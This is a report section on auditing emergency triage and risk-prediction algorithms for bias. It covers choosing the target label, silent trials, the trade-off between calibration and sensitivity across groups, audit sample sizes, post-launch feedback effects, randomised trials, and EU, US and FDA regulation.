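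The auditor then writes down each algorithm's ideal target (what it should predict, given the decision it informs) and its actual target (the recorded variable it does predict). In the playbook's worked example, the team using a care-management tool calls it a "risk engine" but cannot say which variable it predicts. According to the developer's promotional material, it predicts next year's spending.

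The playbook applies the same test to the ESI. The ideal target is a medical condition that needs immediate attention, but the actual target is the nurse's view of acuity combined with the resources the patient is likely to use. Resource use varies by race and insurance among equally ill patients. At one large academic medical centre, emergency physicians and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and data scientists translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes. The ESI caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. The playbook gives no figures, but the disparity is in the same direction as in the Kaiser audit.

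A hospital can test a tool's label before seeing any scores, using only its own records and the name of the label. Suppose a vendor trained its model to predict admission. The hospital takes last year's patients who turned out to have a time-critical illness, including those diagnosed later elsewhere, and counts how many it admitted at the first visit. If it admitted 90% of these patients in one group and 80% in another, the label is biased against the second group, whatever AUC the vendor reports. A vendor that will not say what its model predicts should fail the audit at this stage.

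### Before launch

In a silent run, the software scores real patients as they arrive, but nobody sees the scores. *The silent trial* shows why this is worth doing. It describes a model that predicted from images whether infants had a blocked kidney. The model's AUC was 0.90 before the silent run and 0.50, no better than chance, during it. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

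Silent runs are often too short to reveal undertriage. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran silently for six months and 1,052 admissions. That may be enough to test predictions of length of stay, since every patient provides an outcome to check. But if 2% of emergency patients are critically ill, 1,052 visits would include only about 21 of them, and an estimated sensitivity of 65% could be off by 20 points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to five points takes about 350 critically ill patients, or 17,500 visits, which would take a department with 40,000 visits a year a little over five months.

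The hospital should judge the silent scores against a measure that the developers did not use for training. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) did this in a Swedish trial of ambulance dispatch, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. They trained models to predict four outcomes: abnormal findings when the ambulance crew arrived, treatment by the crew, transport with lights and sirens, and admission or death. They then judged the tool by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up how abnormal a patient's vital signs are, based on the first set the crew recorded. They reasoned that a model should not get an advantage over dispatchers merely because it learned one particular definition of need.

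The separation was incomplete because the researchers weighted the four predictions 4:2:1:1 so that the total would behave like NEWS. This gave the tool some help that the dispatchers did not have. An auditor should check whether anyone used the evaluation measure to train or tune the model.

The last test before launch is to change one detail at a time in real records and see whether the recommended level changes. The details should include those that have misled language models, such as a history of frequent visits. As in the tests of those models, each edit needs a control, and the auditor needs the patient's outcome to judge the new recommendation. For a model that takes only structured data, it is also worth deleting the medical history to see whether the software treats a patient with no recorded history as healthy.

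### When two fair measures disagree

A hospital can use the silent run to compare groups by calibration or by sensitivity, and a tool can be equally well calibrated for two groups but more sensitive for one. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients, and the tool flags anyone with a risk above 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 20% risk (flagged) | 200 | 100 |
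| Patients at 2% risk (not flagged) | 800 | 900 |
| In danger and flagged | 40 | 20 |
| In danger and missed | 16 | 18 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 53% |
| False alarms among those not in danger | 17% | 8% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the tool misses almost half of the patients in danger in group B and fewer than a third of those in group A. This is because a larger share of the patients in danger in group B look fairly well.

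This is a mathematical constraint, and better programming cannot remove it. Write *p* for the share of a group in danger and *v* for the share of flagged patients who are in danger. Then

false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × sensitivity.

Here *v* is 20% in both groups, but *p* is 5.6% in group A and 3.8% in group B. With *v* equal and *p* different, the groups cannot have both the same sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate. Chouldechova (2017) derived this relation, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for whole risk scores, except when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of the outcome. Data Responsibly's *Fairness Reader* (2024) reprints both papers.

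In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the decision. Calibration matters most for a care programme, because a place is expensive and giving it to someone who does not need it takes it from someone who does. For a first look by an emergency doctor, missed cases matter more than false alarms, because the look takes little time and the doctor can always send the patient back to wait. This seems to understate the burden on a department with forty people waiting, but the conclusion is right for undertriage, because accurate percentages for group B do not help a patient in that group whose sepsis is missed.

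Requiring equal sensitivity has the same drawback as setting a minimum sensitivity for each group. Bringing group B up to 71% would mean flagging about 350 people at 2% risk while 800 people in group A with the same risk keep waiting. So it makes sense to check calibration against the measure of need first. If group B's patients are in more danger than group A's at the same score, the score is wrong, and the hospital should re-examine the label or the inputs. If calibration holds and sensitivity still differs, the model probably has too little information about group B, and the better remedies are an interpreter, a fuller drug history or a lower cut-off for everyone. Unequal false-alarm rates matter least here, although staff might start to take a group's flags less seriously if many are false alarms.

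### How many visits an audit needs

Undertriage is uncommon enough that chance can hide a real change. To compare two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, an auditor needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

visits in each group. The 1.96 means that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 that it detects a real difference 80% of the time. For a rise from 3.0% to 3.56%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0634 / 0.0000314, or roughly 16,000 visits per group. The rise is about a fifth, close to the gap between Black and White patients in the Kaiser audit.

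| Undertriage rates to tell apart | Visits needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3.0% and 3.56% | 16,000 |
| 3.0% and 4.23% | 3,600 |
| 3.0% and 6.0% | 750 |

A department with 40,000 visits a year, a tenth of them by patients from one minority, would need four years to collect 16,000 visits from that group. Because there are many more patients to compare them with, about 8,600 visits from the group would be enough, but collecting those would still take just over two years. Ten such departments that pooled their records under the same definitions could collect 16,000 in about five months. Small hospitals therefore have to share data, or let a regional body or the vendor pool it for them. The true requirement is somewhat higher because the formula treats visits as independent, even though the same nurse triages many patients and some patients come many times.

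An audit that checks only critically ill patients still needs data from many visits. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 65% to 55% takes about 373 critically ill patients per group. If they make up 2% of visits, that means about 18,600 visits per group.

Intersecting groups are even harder to audit. In the same department, if half of the minority patients are women and a fifth of those women are over 65, minority women over 65 make about 400 visits a year, so collecting the required 16,000 would take 40 years. An auditor who divides patients by two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands has 40 groups to check, and at the 5% level should expect two false alarms even if the tool is fair. Tightening the test to prevent these false alarms roughly doubles the requirement, to about 33,000 visits per group.

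An audit can still find gaps at intersections, because gaps there can be wider and so easier to detect. The 41% gap between Black men and White women in the Kaiser audit (second row of the table) would show up with 3,600 visits from each group. For smaller groups, statistical models can use data from similar groups, but they also pull unusual results towards the average, and an unusual result may be the one that matters. Reading every missed case in a small group is slow, but it can reveal causes that an error rate would not, such as a relative interpreting badly.

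### After launch

Once a tool is in use, the hospital should track how long patients wait for a doctor and for their first important treatment, broken down by group, level and eventual diagnosis. If the software puts two people at level 2 and one waits ten minutes and the other fifty, an audit of levels alone would miss the difference.

An audit should also record each time a nurse rejects a recommendation, in which direction, and for whom. A fair tool can still produce an unfair queue if nurses accept 90% of its recommendations to move patients up for one group and 70% for another. Very few rejections can also be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes this bias as more likely in urgent situations, when staff have little time to consider anything else.

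Overrides are not always mistakes, so the auditor has to look at how they turned out. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the patient the tool ranked highest in 80.9% of cases. The patient they chose had the highest NEWS, or tied for it, in 68.3% of cases, and Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following the tool would have raised this to 72.2%. By that measure, the overrides did slight harm on balance, but dispatchers may have learned something from a voice on the phone that vital signs don't show.

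The most important patients to follow are those who waited at a low priority level and went home. The hospital should count how many of them, within seven days, die or return to any hospital with a time-critical illness, with a separate count for those whom the software moved down.

### Why a tool that works can look broken

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients who each have a 20% risk of a bad outcome if they wait, and leaves 900 unflagged with a 1% risk. During the silent run, 20 flagged patients and 9 unflagged ones have the bad outcome. After launch, the flagged patients see a doctor at once and their risk falls to 8%.

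| | Bad outcomes, flagged | Bad outcomes, not flagged | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| In use | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| In use, with five outcomes missing from the record | 8 | 4 | 67% |

The tool has prevented 12 bad outcomes, which lowers its measured sensitivity by 22 points and makes its predictions look far too high. In the last row, five of the nine missed patients died at home or went to another hospital, so the record includes only four of them. The two distortions nearly cancel out, and a manager comparing 67% with 69% would conclude that nothing had changed.

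*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same loop for hospital readmissions, where a high-risk score leads staff to arrange follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. If developers retrain the model on the new data, it will estimate such patients' risk at 8%. It may then stop flagging them, and they will go back to waiting, with a risk of 20%. If the outcome is treatment instead of death, the bias is in the opposite direction, as it may have been in the TriageGO evaluation.

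According to *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), AUC and accuracy are biased after launch unless the auditor adjusts for each patient's chance of getting the treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes avoiding the need to estimate that chance by tracking how often outcomes occur at each level of risk among patients who received only standard care. This works if, among patients with the same recorded facts, the choice of whom to treat was unrelated to their actual risk. Triage nurses probably break that condition every day, because a flagged patient whom they leave to wait is likely to have looked better than the record suggests.

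A simpler protection is to measure how much danger patients are in before the tool's scores can have much effect on it. During the Swedish trial, a monitoring committee tracked how closely the scores matched patients' vital signs when the crew arrived. Once, early in the trial, the committee suspected that the match had worsened, and the researchers retrained the model. An emergency department could use the first doctor's examination in the same way. The measure is imperfect because patients can get worse while they wait, and some dangerous illnesses leave vital signs normal.

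### Reviews, staggered launches and trials

The surest way to find missed patients is to check the patients the software ranked low. English hospitals have done this with DERM, an AI tool that assesses pictures of skin lesions so that patients with harmless ones can leave the urgent cancer pathway. In NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, consultant dermatologists reviewed the cases that the tool had classed as low risk and overturned 754 potential discharges, or 36%. Seven of the 754 turned out to be cancer, mostly of a slow-growing kind, which is about one cancer for every 300 low-risk cases.

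Reviewing a random sample would have taken much less work, but it would have been a much weaker check. A random 10 per cent of those roughly 2,100 cases would have contained 0.7 of the seven cancers on average, and about half of such samples would have contained none. Random review works well for estimating how often a tool misses people in a large service, but it gives a small service little reassurance.

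In the evaluation's economic model, costs and health effects were slightly better at every site without the second read, though the results were inconclusive overall, and some staff wanted to keep it. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that new sites consider starting with a second read and dropping it once they are confident in the process, except for patients with black or brown skin, who should continue to get one. NICE, which advises the health service on new treatments, lists the tool's accuracy in those patients among the gaps in the evidence. The same approach would suit emergency triage. A senior nurse could at first check every patient the software moves down, and later only a random share, while still checking every such patient from groups too small to audit.

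In a staggered launch, hospitals adopt the tool at different times, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The TriageGO evaluation had no such group, although a staggered launch across its three departments would have been too small to show much. A health system with twenty departments could learn far more by randomizing the order.

Randomised trials give the clearest answer, and the Swedish one shows that they are feasible. It covered 1,245 situations at two dispatch centres where at least two low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. The software scored every patient, and in randomly selected situations it showed the dispatcher which patient ranked highest. The first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS in 62.5% of situations without the tool and 68.3% with it, counting ties as correct. Random choice would have achieved 55.7%,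 so dispatchers without the tool did only modestly better than chance, and the tool nearly doubled their advantage.

The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing only the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is significant. They stopped short of the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the randomisation when it denied them the tool, since 200 of the 350 randomisations that the researchers excluded as protocol violations had begun in the control group. The trial also measured only who got the ambulance first, so it does not show that the tool improved survival.

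The Swedish trial's design is still worth copying. Randomising individual patients does not work well in a queue, because moving one person up moves someone else down. The trial instead randomised each set of competing patients together, so those given priority and those made to wait were in the same arm. An emergency department could randomise whole days, with the tool visible on some and hidden on others. Detecting a ten-point fall in sensitivity would take about 18,600 visits per arm. A department with 40,000 visits a year could reach that in about a year, or a little longer because patients on the same day share the same staff and crowding. One department could not detect such a fall in each minority group, so equity questions would need several departments.

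### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three main sets of rules that names triage. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that prioritizes ambulance dispatch. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale.

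None of those duties applies yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028. Triage software that also counts as a medical device could fall into both categories, and its maker may argue for the later date.

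Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by December 2027 is exempt until somebody substantially modifies it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives vendors an odd incentive to leave a bad label alone, because replacing it in 2028 might well count as a substantial modification and bring on all the duties. The amendments do not oblige anyone to look for bias, but they help auditors by widening the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct it where this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

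The Act comes closest to requiring a justified label. Providers must document what a system is designed to optimise for, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices. The Act's data rules also cover assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A vendor that used admission as the training label would have to document and explain that choice. But the Act sets no standard for judging the explanation, and providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

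In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* lists the prohibited grounds as race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. The rule's definition includes non-automated tools, so it should cover the ESI on paper as well as TriageGO.

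The rule survived a court challenge to the 2024 regulations. In October 2025, a Mississippi court struck down other provisions to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those provisions, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the regulations remain in force.

Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The duty covers most triage models, since nearly all of them use age. But because it starts from the inputs, a hospital could review every one without checking what the model predicts. Optum's algorithm did not use race, but it was biased against Black patients through its label, the outcome it was trained to predict.

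Courts might look more closely at the choice of proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues point to *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set minimum heights and weights for its guards. The prison system wanted strong guards, but it used body size as a proxy when it could have tested strength directly. Because that was an employment case, it is uncertain how far the reasoning would apply to a hospital that used spending as a proxy for need.

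The third set of rules concerns medical devices. In guidance dated 29 January 2026, the FDA explains which decision support software it will treat as a device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, including that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The agency considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

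The guidance's examples of devices include alerts for sepsis and stroke, software that detects deterioration from hourly readings, and an algorithm that determines whether a stroke patient should transfer to a specialist centre. The guidance doesn't mention emergency department triage, but a tool that recommends a triage level within seconds seems to be a device too, though the guidance is not binding and a vendor could dispute that classification. Software that advises patients directly also meets the definition of a device, but the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of this software. A care-management score that predicts a year ahead is less likely to count as a device.

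| | Covers emergency triage software? | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone justify the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by name | Duties start in December 2027 or later | The provider must document it and give reasons, with no set standard |
| Section 1557 rule | Yes, as a decision support tool | In force | No, the duty to search starts from the inputs |
| FDA guidance | Probably, as a time-critical device | Current, not binding | No |

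The maker of a device has to show that it is safe and effective for its stated use. A reviewer could ask whether admission is a fair test of a tool whose stated use is to find the sickest patients, but the guidance doesn't require this. For now, a hospital can get an answer most quickly through the purchase contract, by refusing to pay until the vendor names the label, explains why it was chosen, and agrees to let the hospital keep every score for its own audits.
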